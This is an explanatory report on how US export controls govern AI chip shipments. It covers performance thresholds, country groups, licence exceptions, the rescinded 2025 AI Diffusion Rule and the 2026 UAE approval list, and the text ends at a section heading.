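# Trusted compute zones and licence exceptions: how the United States and its partners share access to AI chips

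## How AI chip exports are controlled and what a licence exception does

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces these rules. The first controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022 and mainly targeted China. BIS revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the rules have changed several times since, most recently in July and November 2026.

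Over the same years, Washington has also made it easier for recipients it trusts to get chips, provided they meet conditions. "Trusted compute zone" is a descriptive name for the places that get this easier access, and has no standing in US law. The term covers three levels of access. BIS can move a whole country to a list with looser export rules. It can approve a company by name, even in a country where other buyers still need a licence. Or it can vet a single data centre and let suppliers ship there without applying for a licence each time.

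### Why chips give a government leverage

Advanced AI chips suit export controls because few countries make them and they are hard to copy. Nvidia designs most of them, followed by AMD, Google and a few others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all the leading designs. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and on American design software and American tools for etching and inspecting wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A government with authority over one of these suppliers can affect every later step in the supply chain, and the United States has authority over several.

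Chips are also easier to track than trained AI models because they are physical objects, while a model is a file that a thief can copy in minutes. Each server has a serial number, a power supply and a physical address. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of processors, and purchases on that scale leave invoices and customs records.

This advantage is limited because counting chips does not reveal who is using them over a network. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014. Under that interpretation, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The rule of November 2026 narrows this gap. The leverage is also not permanent. Huawei sells Chinese-made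 alternatives, and the threat of refusal is effective only while American-designed chips remain better or more plentiful.

### One shipment through the rules

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells machines containing a thousand Nvidia H100 processors to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. Neither company is American, and the goods never touch US territory. *Steps for Using the EAR*, part of the regulations issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the order of analysis. It bases an exporter's obligations on five facts: the item, its destination, its recipient, the recipient's intended use, and any other conduct by the recipient, such as financing a weapons project, that would rule it out. The exporter works through these itself and may classify its own goods without consulting BIS, but it is responsible for any mistake in the classification.

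Goods made abroad usually come under US export controls through the foreign direct product rule, which covers items produced with US technology, software or equipment. Under the version for advanced chips, an item must meet both a product scope, which concerns what it is and how it was made, and a destination scope, which concerns where it is going. Both are set out in the *AI Diffusion Rule*, a January 2025 measure from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that would have sorted countries into tiers but was never enforced. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide destination scope. An H100 fabricated in Taiwan therefore falls under the EAR wherever it is going.

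The same kind of rule applies to factories. When BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, its register of restricted companies, it also made them subject to a foreign direct product rule. Foundries anywhere then needed a US licence to send them the developers' own chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

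**Is the chip powerful enough to count?** The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989 × 16 gives about 15,800 TPP. That is more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest category of the control list begins. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 36,000 TPP. Multiplying by bit length makes it possible to compare chips that work at different precisions. The B200 can perform twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, but 4,500 × 8 is also 36,000. These figures exclude "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in a calculation and often doubles the number in a manufacturer's brochure.

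The limits BIS sets affect which chips companies build. The 2022 controls also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links. National Law Review (2023) reported that the 2023 revision dropped this "interconnect bandwidth" test. The revision also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so that designers could not avoid the controls by dividing one large processor into several small ones. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 2,370 TPP, just below a threshold of 2,400.

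TPP can also describe a whole installation. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule on remote access uses a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. That is roughly 760 H100s or 333 B200s, so the thousand H100s in the example would exceed it.

The EAR sorts destinations into lettered country groups that set how each one is treated. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the groups in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A contains members of the international export-control regimes and other favoured partners, and A:5 is its most favoured column. Group B is a general list covering most of the world. Group D lists countries by type of concern: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear matters, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group E contains states that the United States designates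 as supporters of terrorism.

A country can belong to several groups at once, and these can have opposite effects on its access. Until July 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was eligible for some licence exceptions because it was in Group B, but ineligible for others because it was also in D:3 and D:4. Most of these lists also predate the chip controls and serve other purposes. AI chip exports to Saudi Arabia need a licence because the country is in D:4, a column about missiles. Cambodia left D:5 in February 2026 for a reason unrelated to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) cited the end of the US arms embargo, which the White House had announced the previous October.

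As of December 2026, advanced AI chips need a licence for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5. Since 19 November they also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added these five because of the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of controlled goods to a user or country without authorisation to have them. (The rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules had "AI", because an executive order changed the term.) Singapore was added even though it is in A:6, a second tier of favoured destinations. The Taiwanese company's customer is in Malaysia, so the destination alone triggers a licence requirement, which it would not if the customer were in Germany or Japan.

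A company needs a licence for controlled AI chips, wherever it operates, if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore needs one even if a German company there would not. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that BIS introduced this ownership test in November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved part of the requirement to a different section of the EAR, and when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the ownership test still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in guidance of 31 May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

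The new requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries does not cover companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Two data centres in Johor may therefore face different rules for the same servers, depending on which company owns them.

The exporter must also check names against the lists of restricted companies. A 2025 rule would have extended the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026. *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, from the policy tracker PRIA, lists a later document extending the suspension. For now, that rule does not apply to affiliates of listed companies, though the headquarters test may still cover them.

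Exports for weapons programmes and certain military uses require a licence whatever the destination, and the November 2026 rule adds exports for use in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. These controls depend largely on what the exporter knows. The official guidance describes "red flags", such as a customer who declines installation when the price includes it, or who orders 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts. An exporter that encounters a red flag must inquire. Otherwise, it may generally rely on what the customer has told it, although it may not deliberately avoid learning more. This standard is fairly lenient for such valuable goods, and the November rule goes further by requiring chip exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

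If no prohibition applies, the exporter ships under the code "No License Required". If one does, the exporter looks for a licence exception, a standing permission to make a shipment that would otherwise need an individual licence, on stated conditions. Under the order set by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporter first checks a list of circumstances that rule out every exception, then reads the terms of each exception that might fit. The exporter may use the broadest one for which it qualifies. Exceptions mostly lift restrictions based on the goods and the destination. They generally do not lift restrictions based on the customer, and none is available for a party under a denial order, which bars it from US exports altogether.

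The seller is unlikely to find a licence exception that covers the Malaysian sale. The November 2026 rule removed several exceptions created by the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster identify one that survives, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, but it is for producing chips, not running a data centre. Unless the operator has a US parent, the seller must apply for a licence or give up the sale.

### Four forms of permission

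Reports on chip diplomacy often use "licence-free" for anything easier than an ordinary application. The legal differences are considerable.

| Form of permission | Does the licence requirement apply? | What BIS examines beforehand | What the exporter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Yes | The proposed transaction | Applies, waits and follows any conditions |
| Licence exception | Yes, but a standing permission satisfies it | Usually nothing about the particular sale | Confirms that it meets every condition and keeps records |
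| Validated end-user status | Yes, but a general authorisation satisfies it | The recipient | Ships the approved items to that recipient |
| Licence-free access | No | The recipient or class of recipients, when BIS grants the treatment | Still checks end use and end user |

An individual licence is the slowest route, but a licence requirement is not a ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also sets a policy for how it reviews applications, which it can change without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A licence can also carry detailed terms. The terms BIS has published for chip sales to China include a cap on shipments at 50% of the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States, and a requirement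 that the recipient screen remote customers.

The paperwork for a licence is a small burden. When BIS widened the exceptions available for the UAE in July 2026, it expected about 50 fewer licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950 in total. Exporters and their customers presumably gain far more from not having to wait for an official's decision or plan a data centre around a possible refusal. In exchange, the exporter takes on the legal risk. By entering an exception's code on the export filing, it certifies that the shipment qualifies, and it must keep the records for five years.

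A validated end user is a recipient that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters may ship to it without individual licences. BIS opened this older programme to data centres in October 2024. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, a data centre had to meet demanding physical and cyber security standards at the outset. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that its host government also had to give assurances about the technology's safety. The status belongs to the recipient, and BIS can withdraw it, as it did in 2025 for the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix.

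Licence-free access is the broadest kind, because the licence requirement no longer applies to the recipient. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), approved parties in the UAE may receive advanced chips "without a license or license exception". Other buyers in the country still need a licence, even though the UAE is now in A:5. For this reason, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), objected to press coverage that described controlled goods as licence-free for the whole country. The term is easily confused because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) uses "license-free" both for the chips and for goods moving under an exception. The same document notes that restrictions on dangerous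 end uses and end users still apply after approval.

### How earlier systems rewarded allies

Trading access for controls is much older than AI. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. A member needed the agreement of the others to sell a listed item to the bloc. US law also allowed the government to give a country outside CoCom the licensing treatment of a member if that country adopted comparable controls, and neutral states such as Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland obtained benefits in this way. CoCom members did not always enforce the controls well. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, both based in member countries, supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and controllers suited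 to making quieter submarine propellers.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, is looser than its predecessor. Its 42 members, including Russia, agree by consensus on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to export, and none can veto another's sale. Membership still brings advantages in US law, but the United States decides which members receive them. Column A:1 of its country groups consists of the Wassenaar states except Malta, Russia and Ukraine. Because Russia can block new entries to the lists, the United States and several partners began to adopt matching controls outside the arrangement. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewarded these partners with a licence exception, listed in *15 CFR Part 740* as "Implemented Export Control". It allows certain quantum and semiconductor items to be exported without a licence to countries that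 have put equivalent controls into their own law, an arrangement similar to the old bargain with the neutrals.

Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), introduced in 2011, is a general licence exception based on trust in the destination country. It initially covered a wide range of controlled goods for 36 close partners and a narrower range for eight others. Before using it, the exporter must tell the recipient how the goods are classified and obtain a signed statement in which the recipient promises to follow US re-export rules and give the US government documents on request. Goods can therefore move quickly, with a record of which parties are accountable for them.

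Deciding which countries qualify has always been partly a political judgment. India entered the top tier in 2018 without belonging to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, one of the four main control regimes. The UAE followed in 2026 on tighter terms, which allow only approved entities there to receive goods under STA. The exception does not cover the chips themselves. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) lists satellites, some military items and equipment for oil, desalination and civil nuclear power among the goods STA covers, and treats chip access as a separate grant. A data-centre builder can still use STA to import thermal cameras and other security equipment.

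The most generous recent precedent comes from defence trade, which the State Department regulates under separate rules. Since 1 September 2024, much military technology has been able to move between the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom without a licence, in support of their AUKUS security partnership. Congress required a finding that the two allies' export controls were comparable to American ones. To meet this condition, Australia created new offences for passing controlled technology to foreigners, including those inside Australia. The exemption applies only to enrolled "authorised users", and some listed technologies still need a licence.

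## Sorting countries into tiers: the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

The AUKUS exemption covers two close allies. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a far broader rule for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, assigned every country a level of access. BIS never enforced it. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not hold them to the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. It is still the most complete tiered system the United States has designed, with numerical limits for nearly every kind of buyer.

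### A licence requirement for the whole world

Before 2025, advanced AI chips needed a licence only for export to certain groups of countries and to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed state. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for every destination, then eased the requirement by differing amounts for buyers that BIS considered safer. The worldwide requirement was intended partly to let officials see where the chips were going, who would use them and for what. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries to which the chips could be exported without a licence.

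Countries fell into three groups, which lawyers soon called tiers. The top tier held 18 foreign destinations: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 12 European countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). BIS gave two criteria for choosing them. The government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its partners.

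BIS set no measurable threshold for either criterion, and the rule contains no assessment of individual countries. BIS also did not reuse an existing list. Taiwan made the top tier although it is in country group A:6, while Poland, Portugal and Switzerland missed it despite being in the more favoured A:5. The second criterion may explain some of these choices, since it favours places with large technology industries, but a government left out of the top tier could not tell from the rule what it would have to change.

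The most restricted tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, including China and Russia. BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for them, whatever the quantity, and also applied it to companies headquartered there but operating elsewhere. Every other country was in the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* put the number of countries facing caps at about 120. They included Poland, Israel, India and Yemen.

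### Exceptions for allies, factories and small buyers

Three new licence exceptions let most ordinary trade proceed without a licence. The broadest, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), gave the top tier nearly open access. To qualify, a buyer had to be located in a top-tier country, and its headquarters and those of its ultimate parent had to be in top-tier countries too. The Frankfurt subsidiary of a Swiss bank did not qualify, because Germany was in the top tier but Switzerland was not.

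Before the first shipment under AIA, the buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the top tier, not to supply prohibited users or uses, and not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the most powerful controlled models. Purchases of any size required this certificate, but the exporter had to send it to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each.

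The Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) exception protected the supply chain for servers, many of which are assembled in middle-tier countries such as Malaysia and Mexico. Without it, each batch of chips sent there for assembly would have needed a licence. ACM let private companies outside the embargoed states receive chips to develop, produce or store controlled products, provided the finished goods were not destined for Macau or a D:5 country. It excluded companies controlled by a foreign government, and recipients could not use the chips to train models. Exporters had to record how many controlled items entered and left each facility, and update the record at least every six months.

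For small buyers there was Low Processing Performance (LPP). It allowed any one recipient outside the embargoed states to receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100s

That would be enough to equip a university or a medium-sized company, but far too little to train a leading model. BIS defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. The chips had to go directly from the exporter to the owner, without a distributor. The owner had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

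BIS also extended an older exception for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres to all destinations outside the embargoed group. Without that change, the worldwide licence requirement would have applied to high-end graphics cards for desktop computers.

### How much a middle-tier country could receive

A middle-tier buyer that wanted more than 1,700 H100s a year had to apply for an individual licence or become a validated end user. Licence applications counted against a country allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

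790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* likewise puts the total at roughly 50,000. BIS would review applications up to that total under a presumption of approval, and applications beyond it under a policy of denial.

BIS started counting in 2025, so chips already in a country did not use up its allocation. It would subtract from the count any chips that an owner lost, broke, resold or moved elsewhere. Each application needed a purchase order or a firm contract, and licences generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. These rules would have made it hard for a company to reserve part of its country's allocation for a project that might never happen. BIS also planned a public dashboard showing how much of its allocation each country had left.

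A government could as much as double its country's allocation, to 1.58 billion TPP or just under 100,000 H100s, by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. The State and Commerce departments would lead these negotiations, but a company could prompt them. If it wanted more than the allocation allowed, it had to say so in its licence application and name the foreign officials BIS should contact. Countries that reached an agreement would appear on a separate list in the regulations. That list is empty in the February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

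Because the allocation was set in TPP, better chips would not have increased the computing power it allowed. The 790 million TPP covers about 21,900 of Nvidia's B200s, less than half the number of H100s it covers. As a share of what leading developers were using, the allocation would have shrunk by 2027.

This figure was a much narrower limit than the cap on a country's chips that news reports often described. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips sent to data-centre companies with validated status did not count against the country allocation. Shipments under LPP and ACM did not count either. The allocation limited large buyers that BIS had not vetted, which gave them a reason to apply for vetting.

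### Ceilings for vetted data-centre companies

BIS had opened its validated end-user programme to data centres only three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, which split the programme into a universal and a national version. Both had demanding security standards.

Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the United States or another top-tier country. One authorisation let a company build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed states, with 180 days' notice to BIS before chips went to a new site. BIS was to decide on complete applications within 30 days. In return, the company accepted limits on how it spread its AI computing power:

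- no more than 25% outside the top tier;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside the top tier;
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

An American company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would need sites in at least four to use its full share. A company from France or Japan faced the same 25% and 7% limits but did not have to keep any chips in the United States.

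Companies from any country outside the embargoed group could apply for national status. Each authorisation covered one country, so a company from Abu Dhabi or São Paulo that wanted to build in three countries needed three authorisations. BIS could add conditions depending on the location. The ceiling applied to each company in each country and rose over time.

| Period | Ceiling per company per country (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
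|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS appears to have worked in H100s and converted the result, since the numbers in the last column are round. The ceilings are totals for everything installed under the authorisation, not new allowances each quarter. The final figure matches the 320,000 advanced processors given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to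 need. Several companies could hold national status in the same country, each with its own ceiling.

### Testing a 100,000-chip project

Suppose that in early 2025 a Polish company plans a data centre near Warsaw with 100,000 H100s. The project comes to 1,582.4 million TPP.

At 1,700 chips a year, LPP alone would take almost 59 years to supply the project. Individual licences would cover half of it at most, and only if no other buyer in Poland had used any of the allocation. If the Polish government gave the necessary assurances and received the full increase, the allocation would reach 1,580 million TPP. The project would still be about 150 chips short, and nothing would be left in the allocation for other Polish applicants until 2028. The company could buy the missing chips under LPP, but a government would be unlikely to use its whole national allocation on one building.

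National validated end-user status fits the project much better. The company could have 40,000 chips in place in the first quarter of 2025 and 100,000 by the fourth, without using any of Poland's allocation. It would first have to pass vetting of its ownership, customers and dealings with China. It might also need its government's help. Under one part of the rule, Washington "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting national status, while another part makes a government-to-government arrangement a condition of eligibility. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the status.

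Validated companies also could not train a model above the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in a middle-tier country without permission from BIS. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would reach that threshold in about a month. The Polish centre could therefore run the most advanced models for customers and fine-tune them to a limited extent, but not train one from scratch.

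An American cloud company with universal status could build the same centre only if it had the equivalent of at least 1.43 million H100s worldwide, since the centre's 100,000 could be no more than 7% of its holdings. A rival with 200,000 could put only 14,000 in Poland under the same status. Because the limits were percentages, the companies that already owned the most chips could make the largest offers to foreign governments.

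Choosing newer hardware would have delayed the Polish company's plan. A hundred thousand B200s come to 3,600 million TPP, more than twice the enlarged country allocation. The national ceiling would not have been high enough until the last quarter of 2026.

### The case for the rule and the objections

Earlier controls rested on the view that even a few advanced chips were dangerous in the wrong country. The AI Diffusion Rule added an argument about quantity. Training a leading model takes a very large cluster, so a government can let chips spread widely while restricting where the largest clusters go. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the aim was to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and close allies while AI spread globally. Staying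 a generation ahead would also give officials time to study the risks of new models before the means to build them were available everywhere.

This argument depends on computing power continuing to determine which models are most capable. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips, a ceiling set 12 months behind the frontier gives less than 12 months of protection. BIS planned to review the allocations for later years annually, but it had already fixed them through 2027 to give companies a predictable three-year plan, and any revision would make that plan less predictable.

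According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS under the Trump administration said that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with other countries. The original rule included an estimate of only 800 additional submissions, but that figure captures little of the commercial cost. A company planning a multibillion-dollar data centre cares more about whether another firm will use up the country's allocation first than about paperwork.

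Many complaints were about how crude the middle tier was. *The Parting Blow*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, noted that every country in the tier had the same allocation. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same 50,000 H100s as Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000. *Computational Resource Control*, from the New Delhi defence research institute MP-IDSA, pointed out that Singapore, a trusted US partner, was in the same tier as Yemen.

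The rule's defenders could answer that the allocation was only a default. Singapore could negotiate an increase and its companies could qualify for national status, while a Yemeni applicant would have had great difficulty doing either. But a friendly government still had to negotiate for access that neighbours such as Taiwan and South Korea received automatically, and negotiating could at most double its allocation.

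The division of the European Union was harder to defend. Only ten of its 27 members were in the top tier. Most goods move freely within the EU's single market, but under the EAR, sending a server from Madrid to Lisbon is a re-export, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence or an exception for it. Under the headquarters test, a Portuguese cloud company could not use AIA even for a data centre in Spain, where its Spanish competitors could. This would have given investors a reason to choose Spain over Portugal unrelated to land, electricity or skill. Morrison Foerster report that EU officials feared the rule would limit access to chips they needed.

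National authorities, not the EU, license exports and enforce the rules, so the risk of diversion can differ between EU members. That is a reason to assess countries one by one, but the rule contained no finding against Portugal, Poland or any of the other EU members outside the top tier. American and French companies with universal status could also have built data centres in Lisbon without using any of Portugal's allocation. However, the 17 EU members outside the top tier would then have obtained much of their computing power from companies based elsewhere, which would do little for a government that wants a domestic industry.

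Another worry was that restricted buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. The rule tried to discourage this by requiring any company seeking validated status to show that it had ended its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. This would have deterred a data-centre operator that wanted tens of thousands of Nvidia processors, but not a buyer that had been refused them or expected never to pass the vetting.

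### Non-enforcement and a failed replacement

In May 2025, Commerce announced its decision to rescind the rule in a press release, not a regulation, and promised a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, it also issued three guidance documents, asking companies to do more checks themselves. Countries in the former middle tier could now seek chips without a fixed allocation.

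However, the text of the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In August 2026, eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still set out the exception, and the code still contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS was ignoring. This mismatch between the text and the policy caused the confusion over Chinese-owned companies abroad, which BIS cleared up only in May 2026.

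According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in November 2025 whether the press release was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can then vote to disapprove them. Commerce argued that it had only begun rescinding the Diffusion Rule and had told the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

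The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, accepted part of this argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision of 12 May 2026. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final. But it treated the blanket refusal to enforce as a separate rule that Commerce should have submitted, because the announcement had in practice suspended licensing and reporting requirements for companies. GAO also noted that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, though the decision did not oblige Commerce to start enforcing it.

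By then one attempt at a replacement had failed. On 26 February 2026 BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. According to the government's description, quoted in a regulatory blog post, Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), BIS would rescind portions of the AI Diffusion Rule and create "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad securely. BIS withdrew the new rule about two weeks later, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The word "portions" suggests that officials already intended to keep some of the Biden rule.

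They did so in the rule of 19 November 2026. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a measure on remote access and does not mention the rescission, but Morrison Foerster call the rescission a major development. BIS removed several of the licence exceptions and the control on model weights, and returned to licence requirements for particular groups of countries. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. It also kept ACM, so server factories outside the embargoed states can still receive chips without individual licences.

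The five countries that BIS added to the licence requirement on the same day, including Malaysia and Singapore, had all been in the middle tier. Poland and Portugal had also been in that tier, but they are now free of the requirement. The exemption for American companies in the five countries resembles universal status, but it requires the exporter to file reports instead of limiting the share of its chips that a company can place abroad. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

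## Approving named companies: the United Arab Emirates rule of 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule would have placed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in its middle tier, with the same allocation of about 50,000 H100s as Poland or India. Eighteen months later, the UAE got its own rule, which took effect on 10 July 2026. Under this rule, BIS lists the recipients in the country that may receive advanced AI chips without a licence, and every other buyer there still needs one. The rule sets no national allocation and no limit on quantity.

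### A promotion that left the chip controls in place

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 and D:4, the lists for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology, and into A:5. The UAE belongs to none of the four international control regimes behind columns A:1 to A:4, so its new status rests entirely on Washington's decision. Many of the gains are unrelated to AI. For example, companies can now use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone controlled for missile-technology reasons at a UAE trade show, which BIS explains was not possible under the old listing.

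The UAE's promotion alone would have ended the licence requirement on AI chips for most buyers there. BIS was enforcing that requirement only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies headquartered in China or similar countries. BIS therefore had to name the UAE to keep the requirement in place there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this in two ways, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out. For less powerful controlled chips, it wrote the UAE into the text of the regulation. For the most powerful ones, it only explained in the preamble that it would keep enforcing the worldwide requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. In November 2026, BIS replaced that worldwide requirement with one for particular destinations. BIS announced no change for the UAE in its summary of the November rule, so it is reasonable to assume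 that the July terms still apply in December 2026. But an exporter of the most powerful chips now has to check the amended regulation, because the July preamble was about a provision that no longer exists.

### Who is on the list

The approved entities fall into three categories, with different rights.

| Recipient | Chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
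| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Core42 is its subsidiary for cloud computing and AI infrastructure. Their approval is narrower than the eight American approvals, which extend to all subsidiaries. The entry for G42 names one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has its own entry. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* lists no other approved UAE commercial entities, so another company in the group cannot assume that it may receive chips.

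A shipment is exempt from the licence requirement only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and every end user are on the list.

The July list did not include some large American users of AI chips, such as Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave. Since November, either company has been able to receive chips in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter files the required reports, because the exemption there covers any company headquartered in the US. In the UAE, each would need a licence or its own listing. Unlisted American companies therefore have easier access to chips in Malaysia, which BIS considers a diversion risk, than in the UAE, which it has just promoted to A:5.

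### How a company joins the list

A company applies by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, a procedure exporters ordinarily use to find out how the rules apply to a planned transaction. In this case the request leads to a binding decision. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days from receiving the request to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The approval can cover chips, STA or both. After the decision, BIS has five days to notify the company and, if it is approved, begin adding it to the list.

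Three officials take part in the UAE procedure. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the other two but does not need their agreement. The procedure gives the Defense and Energy departments no stated role. Ordinary licence applications can go to those departments, and a department that objects can take the dispute to a higher committee.

For STA, BIS promised to assess national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record. It published no separate standard for chips. The rule also provides no remedy if BIS misses the 30-day deadline, so an applicant with a construction schedule would be unwise to rely on it.

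### Four buyers

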